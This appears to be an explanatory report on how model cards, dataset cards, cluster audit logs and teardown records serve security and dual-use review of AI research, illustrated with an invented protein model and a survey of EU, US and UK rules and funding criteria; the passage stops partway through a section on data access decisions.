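# Audit logs, model cards, dataset cards and teardown records as accountability documents in high-compute AI research

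## The four kinds of record and where they are kept

Research groups that train AI models on large computing clusters leave records that others later use to judge whether the work was secure, and whether its data, model or results could do harm in the wrong hands. Four kinds matter most. A model card is a structured description of a trained model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits. A dataset card similarly describes a dataset's source, contents, collection, permitted uses and limits. An audit log is a computer-generated, time-ordered record of who did what to which data, model or machine. A teardown record documents that a computing environment has closed and what became of its data, accounts, copies and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model).

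Two kinds of review use these records. A security review checks that people, data, models and machines are protected against theft, leakage and unauthorised use. A dual-use review assesses whether legitimate research could also help someone cause serious harm, and under what conditions it may proceed. Both are forms of accountability, which *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) defines as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. The paper adds that an algorithm cannot be answerable for anything, so the duty falls on the organisations that design and deploy it.

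### Who controls the machines

Britain's AI Research Resource is an example of a national facility. The University of Bristol operates one of its clusters, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Cambridge has the other, Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips. A first-time user can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours and must use them within three months, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. (A GPU hour is an hour of work by one GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI training.) The operator of such a machine typically decides who gets an account, what the system logs and how long to keep the logs. The researcher decides most of the rest, including what to write about the model afterwards. A company or hospital that lent data to the project has a contract but usually cannot see what happens on the machine. University clusters work in much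 the same way, except that the operator and the researcher have the same employer.

The balance is different in a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computing service where approved researchers analyse sensitive data but cannot take it away or freely copy out their own results. Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Data egress* procedure, the project team fills in a request form and puts the files in a special folder, a data manager assesses whether they can be released, a system administrator helps to move them, and an authorised contact downloads them. SATRE, a British specification for TREs, is partly meant to make their operation more transparent to data owners and the public. Trained models are also files that researchers may want to export, and SATRE's second version includes control of AI and machine-learning outputs, according to DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted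 Research Environments (SATRE)*.

In corporate research, one firm is the operator, the researcher and often the data owner. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors can usually reach only a model's outputs, because firms treat training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see far more, but they share an interest with the people they audit.

### An invented project

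A made-up project can illustrate all four kinds of record. A university group trains Kestrel, a model that proposes protein sequences for heat-resistant enzymes, on a shared national cluster. Training uses 16 GPUs for three weeks, or 8,064 GPU hours. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them, and the total measures the size of a training run.) Most of the training data are public, but a company, Aldane Enzymes, lends the group 12,400 laboratory measurements that it must delete afterwards.

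### Dataset cards

The dataset card descends from the datasheet, an idea borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a document giving its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. Their revised version of January 2020 has seven groups of questions:

- motivation: why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid
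- composition: what it contains, what is missing, and whether any of it is confidential or identifies people
- collection process: how the data were acquired, by whom, and with what consent and ethical review
- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling
- uses, including tasks for which nobody should use the data
- distribution: recipients, licences and export controls
- maintenance: who looks after the dataset, and any limits on keeping it

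The people who create a dataset write its datasheet. Gebru and colleagues wanted them to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each section when they reached that stage of the work. The researchers opposed automating the answers because datasheets were largely meant to make creators think. An earlier draft had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but people tended to skip it when the researchers tested the questions with product groups at two large American technology companies. The researchers therefore moved its contents into the other sections. On legal advice, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones, so that creators wouldn't have to make legal judgements.

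Several of these questions bear on security, such as those on confidentiality, export controls and retention, though the format was designed mainly for people choosing a dataset. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that the format needs only a few extra questions to serve security as well. Google's "data card" is a lighter version, and the two names now overlap. A short card for the Kestrel data might read:

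The dataset card for Kestrel-Seqs, version 3, describes a dataset built with a public research grant to train Kestrel. The dataset contains 190 million protein sequences, collected from public databases in November 2025, and 12,400 measurements of enzyme stability, on loan from Aldane Enzymes. Preprocessing removed 3.1 million sequences labelled "viral" in the source database, but unlabelled sequences were not screened. The dataset is intended for enzyme engineering, not for work on toxins or pathogens. A list of the public sequences is available on request. The Aldane measurements are confidential and due for deletion by 30 April 2026.

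### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the model card as a companion to the datasheet. The card has nine parts and is meant to be one or two pages long and released with the model. Its intended readers are developers, policymakers, organisations considering adopting the model, and people affected by the model's decisions.

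| Part | What the developer fills in | Kestrel's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Enzyme Design Group; version 1.0, 23 March 2026; 3 billion parameters; 1.2 × 10²² FLOP; contact R. Osei |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Heat-resistant variants of industrial enzymes; not toxins or viral proteins |
| Factors | Groups, instruments or conditions that may change performance | Enzyme family; number of known relatives |
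| Metrics | Performance measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Share of pairs in which the model picks the more stable variant |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | 2,400 pairs held back from the Aldane measurements |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise a basic outline | Kestrel-Seqs, version 3 |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | 81% overall; 64% for families with few known relatives |
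| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Labelled viral proteins removed from training data; no test of the model on them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No laboratory test yet of any proposed enzyme |

The model card was originally meant to expose uneven performance. Its two worked examples were a smile detector that, when it detected a smile, was wrong more often for older men than for other groups, and a classifier of toxic comments whose first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card was not designed for security review, and none of its nine parts has a prompt about where the weights are stored or who can copy them. Other AI documentation formats were not designed for security review either. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed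 39 studies proposing such formats and found that 61% of the focus on audiences went to developers and 13% to compliance officers. People fill in 78% of the formats by hand.

Newer documents supplement the card. A system card is a longer document that AI developers publish with a major model, covering safety tests and safeguards as well as performance. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes another document, which would record an evaluation's assumptions, its limits and the reasons for its design.

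### Audit logs

Logs are much older than cards, and *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from NIST, the US standards institute, is still a good guide to them. An entry should contain the time of the event, the user's ID, the program or command, and the result. Logging can happen at several levels. The system can record each attempt to log on, successful or not. An application such as a database can record which rows somebody read or changed. A log of user activity can hold every command, and NIST recommends keeping the command's details too, because knowing that someone tried to delete a log file is far more useful than knowing that they used the delete command.

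On a research cluster, a good deal of the log comes from the scheduler, the program that shares out processors among users. A three-week run normally appears there as a chain of shorter jobs. Four entries from Kestrel's log:

```
2026-03-02 09:00:04  user=rosei  project=bp217  start job 88121, 16 GPUs   ok
2026-03-11 02:14:37  user=tvane  project=bp204  read bp217/stability.csv   denied
2026-03-23 09:00:11  user=rosei  project=bp217  end job 90467              ok
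2026-03-24 16:42:50  user=mlind  project=bp217  copy kestrel-1.0 (12 GB)

to external address        ok
```

Software writes each line of an audit log as the event happens, mainly for administrators and security staff, but also for investigators if something goes wrong. NIST leaves it to managers to decide beforehand what the software records, weighing the sensitivity of the data against the cost of logging. System managers also decide how long to keep the files, which stay with the operator, on the system or in an archive. The files can be enormous, and NIST estimates that removing entries of little security interest, such as those from nightly backups, may alone halve the number of entries. Because an intruder may try to alter the files, tamper-evident logs are designed to reveal any later change.

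### Teardown records

"Teardown record" is a working label, and no published standard appears to define one. The word "teardown" comes from organisations such as the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which uses it for closing a secure environment. The Institute's *Request TRE teardown* instructs the project team to confirm that the project is over, enter its name on a termination form, and have the named parties sign the form. Under *Validate TRE teardown request*, the operating team checks the project's folder for the signed form and proceeds with the teardown if the signatures are correct.

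Because the signatures come before the closure, the form is good evidence that somebody authorised a teardown but rather weak evidence that one took place. It is no evidence of deletion, because according to the instructions, tearing down the computing infrastructure leaves both input and output data intact. The Alan Turing Institute's *Processes* page lists "Delete data" as a separate procedure, and the Institute's *Teardown TRE* page consists of two instructions, to take down the environment and to delete inactive users.

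Data protection has documents that do account for the contents. UK Biobank's *Closing your project* requires researchers who have used its health data to go through a list of storage locations, mark whether each one held the data, and select the method of deletion. They enter this in UK Biobank's own system, so the data owner holds the record. Under a University of Sheffield procedure for health service data, data staff supply the IT department's job ticket as evidence of deletion, and information governance staff ask the project team about other copies, including data derived from the original. Both then sign a certificate of destruction for NHS Digital, which supplied the data.

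The nearest thing to a standard form for a teardown record is the sample "Certificate of Sanitization" in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2014). NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) replaced that edition and, according to a vendor's page, BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, keeps a sample certificate with some changed fields. The certificate is for storage media, though, and a cluster user's files are typically scattered across shared disks that others still use. Nobody will wipe or shred those disks just because one project has ended.

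Closure need not mean deletion either. Under the Health Informatics Centre's *Archiving a Project Dataset*, staff keep datasets at the end of a project for possible reuse or audit. A useful teardown record therefore has to cover what survives as well as what has gone. The operator and the project team would make it together at the end of the work, mainly for the data owner and for later reviewers. Kestrel's might look like this:

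Project bp217 closed on 30 April 2026 at the request of R. Osei, and all four of its accounts are disabled. The Aldane measurements were deleted from project and temporary storage, and their backups expire on 30 May 2026. The model weights were deleted from the cluster, but one copy was kept on the group's own server. The project team knows of no other copies. R. Osei signed the teardown record for the project, and the duty manager signed for the cluster.

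### Statement, trace and assertion of absence

A card is a statement by an interested party. Kestrel's developers chose the test, reported the score and decided how much to disclose about the viral proteins. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards. Gebru and colleagues likewise wrote that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Even an honest developer can leave out details. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, compares two of Meta's model cards. The card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with percentages, while the card for its successor, LLaMA 2, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data.

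A system writes a log automatically, so the entry about the copy on 24 March would exist whether or not the group wanted it known. This is the log's main advantage over a card, which people write. But a log covers only the events that somebody set the system to record, and its entries often give little information about them. This one links the copying to the account "mlind", but it does not show who was using the account, who owns the external address, or whether the group had agreed to the transfer.

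A teardown record is someone's claim that a thing no longer exists. This claim is harder to support than the other two because the data could always be somewhere nobody looked. UK Biobank's form sensibly replaces "it is gone" with a list of named places, each of which a person can in principle check. The line "none known to the project team" on Kestrel's record is honest but much weaker, because it describes only what the team knows.

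Real documents mix the three. The job ticket in Sheffield's procedure is a trace attached to an assertion of absence, and a developer may copy a GPU-hour figure from the scheduler into a card. It therefore helps to classify each line separately, according to who or what produced it.

### What the records can support

Raji and colleagues' five-stage method for internal audits (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection) makes collecting the records a separate stage. The auditor works from a checklist of the documents that development should have produced, including datasheets and model cards. These are often spread across teams or missing, in which case the auditor may require the team to write them after the fact or may draft them personally. A card written for an audit is weaker evidence of what the developers knew during development. Clusters make collection harder because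 different organisations hold the records. For example, the Alan Turing Institute's *Log TRE Creation* procedure puts the deployment log in a project folder and an entry in a central spreadsheet, both belonging to the operator, while the researchers' cards may be on a public website.

Suppose the records are kept together, and in October 2026 a second laboratory is found to be running Kestrel. The file can help identify who is responsible. The model card lists a group and a contact, and the log links the copying to one account. Raji and colleagues would add a stakeholder map listing who took part in the work and in what role, because an account name does not show who had the authority to approve a transfer.

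The log also helps reconstruct events. It dates the copying of the weights to five weeks before the closure, when the project was still running, but it doesn't record why the group left unlabelled sequences unscreened. To document such decisions, Raji and colleagues borrow the design history file from medical devices, a running collection of documents that lets an outsider follow the main choices in a product's development.

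A reviewer may also want to check a particular claim, such as the teardown record's statement that one copy survives, on the group's server. If the external address in the log belongs to that server, the two records agree, and the second laboratory got its copy some other way. If the address belongs to someone else, the teardown record is wrong. The log can't be used to test the claim about viral proteins, so someone has to examine the dataset or the model.

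Permission differs from the other three because the decision comes before the act. An official at a secure environment has to decide whether a file may leave. A company that makes DNA to order has to decide whether to produce a sequence that Kestrel proposed. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* that such companies cannot easily tell whether a designer had safe objectives. They call ordinary documentation "mutable and tool-specific" and propose that design software produce signed logs to accompany the sequence. They rank some obstacles above any technical one, including that few institutions have the capacity to review such logs and act on them.

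## What laws, standards and access rules require

Legislatures, standards bodies and the organisations that allocate computing time all set rules that affect these records. The rules show what their makers expect a record to establish. They are weaker evidence of practice, since a rule can exist for years before anyone enforces it. Most of the binding rules concern AI that somebody sells or releases, so a university group could train Kestrel, the invented protein model, without writing a card and still not break any of them.

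### The AI Act's exemption for research

The broadest law is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or identify faces at a distance. A separate set of duties covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

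Two paragraphs of *Article 2*, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, exclude most research from the EU AI Act. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 exempts any research, testing or development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. According to the Act's preamble, on the same site, the reason is that the law should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research.

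The exemption in paragraph 6 depends on purpose, but the one in paragraph 8 depends on timing, so it also covers a company's training run until the product is released. Both paragraphs cover the university group while it trains Kestrel on a shared cluster. If the group later gives the weights to other scientists for their research, paragraph 6 probably still applies. It is less clear what happens if Aldane Enzymes, the company that lent the data, starts using the model to design products that it sells. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use, so a firm does not escape the Act merely by keeping a model in house, though how far this reaches into corporate research is open to argument.

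The exemption does not affect other laws. Data protection rules still apply to personal data in a research project, and so does any contract with a data owner. Kestrel's duty to delete the Aldane measurements comes entirely from such a contract.

### Logs and technical files for high-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, or helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. For most systems, the provider works out which events those are. The Act lists a minimum only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that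 led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

The logs that Article 12 requires are records of a finished system in use. The log of a face-recognition system would show which officer confirmed a match, but not who copied the weights during training. The cluster log that could settle the question about Kestrel is a different record, which Article 12 does not require anyone to keep.

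Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months is short for an investigation. Kestrel's weights left the cluster on 24 March 2026, and the second laboratory was discovered in October. An operator that kept logs for only six months could have erased the entry on 24 September.

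Current logging usually captures inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. No court has tested this reading, but it fits the wording of the law, since a log can hardly help to monitor a system's operation if it leaves out the people operating it.

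Alongside the logs, a provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include "datasheets" describing the training data and its provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning, as well as test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The signatures identify individuals, whereas an ordinary model card often names only a group. The provider must keep this file for ten years and show it to the authorities and to the bodies that assess conformity, but has no general duty to publish it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products.

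The European Union's main duties for high-risk AI systems, including the logging rule, are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists both dates for the logging rule. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were late. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

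Once the duties apply, fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for a small one. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. It also lets small firms and small mid-caps use a simplified technical documentation form, which the Commission must produce and assessment bodies must accept. A start-up's file may therefore be less detailed than a large company's for a system of the same risk.

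Article 4a, added by amendment, comes fairly close to a rule on teardown. It allows providers to use especially sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They must record why other data would not work, control and document access to the data, and keep other parties away from it. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The European Union did not require a certificate or other proof of deletion, though some secure data environments do.

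### Documents for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to produce three documents, each for a different set of readers, and a policy for complying with copyright law.

The fullest of these documents is the technical documentation, which covers training, testing and evaluation results. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, and national authorities can ask for it, and they must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it must cover the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the number of parameters, the provenance of the data, and the computing power and energy used. The Commission can set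 methods for measuring computing power and energy use so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. No such method applies to ordinary model cards, so readers of Kestrel's have to take its FLOP figure on trust.

Companies that build the model into their own systems receive a second document, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits, again subject to trade secret protection.

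The public gets only a summary of the training content. Providers write it using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers the provider and model, the data sources, and how the provider processed the data. For web text, a large provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The summary resembles the composition and collection parts of a dataset card, and it would help a copyright holder more than a security reviewer. A reviewer cannot tell from a list of domains whether a particular hazardous document was in the data, or who had access to the collected files.

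Article 53 sets no period for keeping the documents, but signatories to the accompanying voluntary code of practice are expected to keep old versions of the technical documentation for ten years after release. myctrl.tools' *Art. 53 General-Purpose AI Model Obligations*, a compliance reference, puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

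Providers of open models are exempt from writing the technical documentation and the document for other companies if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. They still need a copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption makes sense if documentation is a substitute for access, because outsiders can test an open model themselves. It makes less sense for dual-use review, because nobody can recall open weights. A reviewer would want the developer's own account of the risks before release, but the Act doesn't require the fuller documentation here.

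The exception does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The cybersecurity duty comes closest to covering the security of a training cluster, but the Act requires adequate protection without listing the records that would demonstrate it.

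Kestrel falls well outside both categories. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Kestrel used about an eighth of that compute, and it generates protein sequences. Even a much larger specialised biological model would normally fall outside, because the test is based on breadth, even though a narrow model can raise greater dual-use concerns.

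### California, New York and Congress

American state law sets its threshold by size and money. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report on their website with the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A short model card contains much of the same information.

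Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. A company may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.

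New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same computing threshold and a similar transparency report. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger. It is also stricter on repeat offences, raising the maximum penalty from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Several bills before Congress would add federal duties for frontier developers, but none has become law.

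Neither state law requires a dataset card, a cluster log or a teardown record. Both require a transparency report only when a model is released, so an unreleased model does not need one. The framework on protecting weights does cover unreleased models, but it is the company's own description of its policy. An inspector would still need the access log to check whether the company followed that policy at a particular time.

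### NIST's draft standard for cards

A standard could in principle fill gaps in legislation by specifying what a good card contains. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), published for comment that September, proposed common templates for documenting datasets and models. It covered only documents for the public, not records for internal use or audits. It also excluded the documentation of whole AI systems, which NIST considered too little studied to standardise.

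*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) expanded the outline into a full draft for NIST in July. The dataset template has seven fields: identity, intended use, rights and restrictions, composition and provenance, evaluation, maintenance, and governance. The model template has eight, with design and training in place of composition. The outline recommended filling in every field, but the draft requires only the identifying field and makes most of the others optional. A document that correctly identified the model and gave no other information could therefore conform to the basic model template.

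More demanding versions, which NIST calls profiles, can add subfields and require more of them. The draft includes default profiles for general use, and the dataset profile shows how the draft weighs security. It would apply to Kestrel-Seqs, the invented dataset, as follows.

| Subfield | When the default dataset profile requires it | Kestrel-Seqs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | If the dataset is known to contain information that identifies people | Optional, although the Aldane measurements are confidential |
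| Chain of custody | Never; optional | The group need not record who held the Aldane file |
| Signed hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal any later change) | Never; optional | A reader may be unable to confirm which files the card describes |
| Preprocessing | Never; recommended if there was any | The group should mention the removal of labelled viral sequences, but can conform without doing so |
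| Risk and impact analyses | If somebody has publicly documented harm and traced it to this or a similar dataset | Probably optional |
| Decommissioning date | If the provider has set or acted on such a date | Required if the group plans to stop supporting the dataset |

The condition on risk analysis is the weakest point for dual-use purposes. It concerns harm that has already happened and that someone has traced, whereas a dual-use review is meant to anticipate harm from something new. Similarly, the decommissioning date marks the end of support or circulation, but copies of the dataset can remain on many disks after that date.

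The omissions partly follow from the decision to write for the public. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation can help attackers, and they advise leaving out private and proprietary information. They also note that gathering material for a card can cause a leak if staff copy sensitive data to a place with poor access controls. They expect internal records to be more thorough than public ones and suggest saving partial records at milestones during development. Saving records this way would address a problem Raji and colleagues describe, in which teams write documents only when an auditor arrives, but the templates cannot enforce this advice.

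The document is voluntary. A "shall" in it applies only to those who want to claim they conform, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. According to the project page, NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision may be final. The document will then go to an American standards committee, which may propose it to the international body for AI standards, so its contents could change again.

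### Guidance for the clusters themselves

NIST's guidance on high-performance computing applies to the machine rather than to a dataset, model or product, as the earlier rules do. Its Special Publication 800-223, published in February 2024, divides a cluster into four zones. Users log in through the access zone, jobs run in the computing zone, files sit in the storage zone, and administrators control everything from the management zone. This division helps in reading logs because a theft of model weights might leave records of a login in the access zone, a file read in the storage zone and a transfer out through the access zone. A reviewer who receives only the scheduler's log would miss most of these records.

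A companion document, which NIST issued as a draft in January 2025, adapts 60 security controls to such machines. The controls come from NIST's general catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which is more specific about logs than any of the AI laws. The catalogue adds the event's location and source to the contents that NIST's 1997 bulletin recommended for each log entry. Other controls cover protecting the log from tampering and keeping it long enough to support later investigations, though each organisation chooses the period. The catalogue also requires staff to wipe storage media before disposal, reuse or release from the organisation's control. None of these happens when one project on a shared disk ends, so even this catalogue does not require a record like the one that closed bp217, Kestrel's project on the cluster.

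US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems. Applying it to a university cluster is good practice, but universities must do so only if a grant, contract or data owner requires it.

### What public computing facilities ask

The organisations that allocate computing time are in the best position to demand records from researchers, because they can refuse applications, can usually close accounts, and work with the operators who hold the logs. However, their published criteria require few records.

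*AIRR Compute Opportunity*, a British government notice of 21 November 2025, offered awards of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours on the AI Research Resource. Even the smaller award is about 25 times what Kestrel used. Independent panels were to judge proposals on four criteria:

- fit with a priority area, and credible research outcomes
- ambition, or an opportunity that would not exist without the AIRR
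- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that progress depends on having more
- ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations

The notice does not mention model cards, dataset cards, audit logs or teardown records, though the fourth criterion could cover all of them. An applicant in engineering biology, one of the call's priority areas, might respond to that criterion with a plan for screening the data, restricting the weights and certifying their deletion, or with a paragraph about the benefits of research. Separate policies on dual-use biology may impose their own requirements, but under the notice the applicant decides what to submit and the panel judges it.

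The *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) from EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that provides European supercomputers, describes its focus as ethical AI. But its three criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, and none is specifically about security or misuse. Successful applicants get six months of free access.

Users of EuroHPC's AI facilities generally agree to acknowledge the resources in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report when the allocation ends, according to EuroHPC JU, and individual calls can add conditions. The general commitment, as EuroHPC describes it, does not include questions about remaining copies, open accounts or the location of the weights. Adding these questions could turn the final report into a teardown record, since it is due when a teardown record would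 be.

These gaps matter more because public research computing mostly falls below the legal thresholds. At the rate assumed for Kestrel's GPUs, the largest British award would deliver about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one-seventh of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about one-seventieth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. All of Isambard-AI, the larger British cluster, would have to run continuously for nearly a year and a half to reach California's threshold. A language model trained with even the smaller award could pass the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, but the provider's duties would begin only if the model were placed on the market rather than kept for research.

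The table shows which of the four records each rule requires. "None" means that the rule or published call does not require the record, though an operator may well keep logs anyway.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Model card or equivalent | Dataset card or equivalent | Audit log | Teardown record | Position of research computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical file, kept ten years | Datasheets within the file | Events during use, kept at least six months | None | Outside until a system reaches the market or service; sole-purpose research stays outside |
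| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; in force | Technical documentation for authorities; another document for companies building on the model | Public summary of training content | None | None | Outside before release; narrow scientific models usually outside afterwards too |
| SB 53; in force. RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Transparency report on release | None | None | None | Outside in practice, below 10²⁶ operations |
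| NIST documentation draft; voluntary | Identity required, the rest recommended or optional | Identity required, more under the default profile | None | None; a decommissioning date at most | Within scope, but under no obligation |
| NIST computing-security guidance; binding mainly on US federal systems | None | None | Contents and protection specified; operator sets retention | None for a project; wiping of media before disposal or reuse | Directly covered, but usually only as good practice |
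| UK AIRR call; closed December 2025 | None | None | None | None | Directly covered; a general criterion on responsible research |
| EuroHPC access terms; in force | None | None | None | None; a report after the allocation | Directly covered; no specific criterion on security or misuse |

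## How reviewers use the records in security and dual-use review

Reviewers read records to make decisions, and a project on a large cluster typically goes through five: whether to admit it, give it the data, let it run, let the trained model leave the cluster, and accept that the project is over. Different people usually make these decisions, and each sees only part of the file.

Suppose the university group that built Kestrel, the invented protein model, plans a second model called Kestrel-V. It would predict how well human antibodies recognise different versions of a virus's surface proteins, so that vaccine designers can choose among those versions. The group wants to adapt an existing biological model using public viral sequences and new laboratory measurements on blood from 900 hospital patients. The hospital keeps the measurements in a trusted research environment (TRE). Someone could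 do harm with Kestrel-V in two unrelated ways, by extracting information about a patient from it or by using it to look for viruses that escape immunity.

### Admission

The first reviewer works for a funder or a computing facility and reads a proposal. At this stage there is no model card or log, and there is at best a draft dataset card. The reviewer has to establish what kind of research is proposed, because some kinds need further review and others cannot get public money.

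American funders now follow the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July to replace its 2024 policy on dual-use research. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research uses a biological agent, could seriously harm society, and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. Work that only might lead to such outcomes counts as "potential" gain-of-function research and can get federal funding after a single government-wide body has reviewed it and recommended that it go ahead.

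This policy relies on a judgement about consequences, whereas earlier ones relied more on lists of pathogens. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from a society of environmental journalists.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent from the computed results and that work would meet either definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor the use of AI in biology instead of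 barring funds for it. Kestrel-V could therefore receive American funding without the special review. If the Kestrel-V group also proposed to build one of the predicted virus variants in a laboratory, that part would probably need the review.

Computational groups may still have to file paperwork, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. Lead investigators who apply for federal life sciences funds must attest in writing whether their project meets the gain-of-function definitions. Kestrel-V's leader would probably have to sign a statement that the project does not meet them.

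Like a model card, the attestation is a statement by an interested party, but the institution must certify that the application is truthful. The government-wide body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, though it could also audit none. A researcher can lose current funding, and eligibility for more for up to five years, over a deliberately false attestation. An auditor would need records to compare with the attestation, but the policy requires an institution's review committee to keep "all records necessary to demonstrate compliance" without listing them. Dated versions of the dataset card and the cluster's log of file access would be obvious candidates.

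Much of this system does not work yet. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one part and 180 in another. CITI Program, a research training provider, points out that the policy is also inconsistent about which institutions need a review committee. One section requires a committee only at institutions whose research has gain-of-function potential, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks regulatory changes, still listed the policy among future changes to watch. Potential gain-of-function work that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already identified remained paused until NIH set its own requirements.

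### Access to the data

The hospital's data committee decides next. It needs to learn from the dataset card what the measurements contain and how strictly to restrict access to them. The committee can rely on data protection law and the consent forms for questions of patient privacy, but it has much less guidance on misuse.

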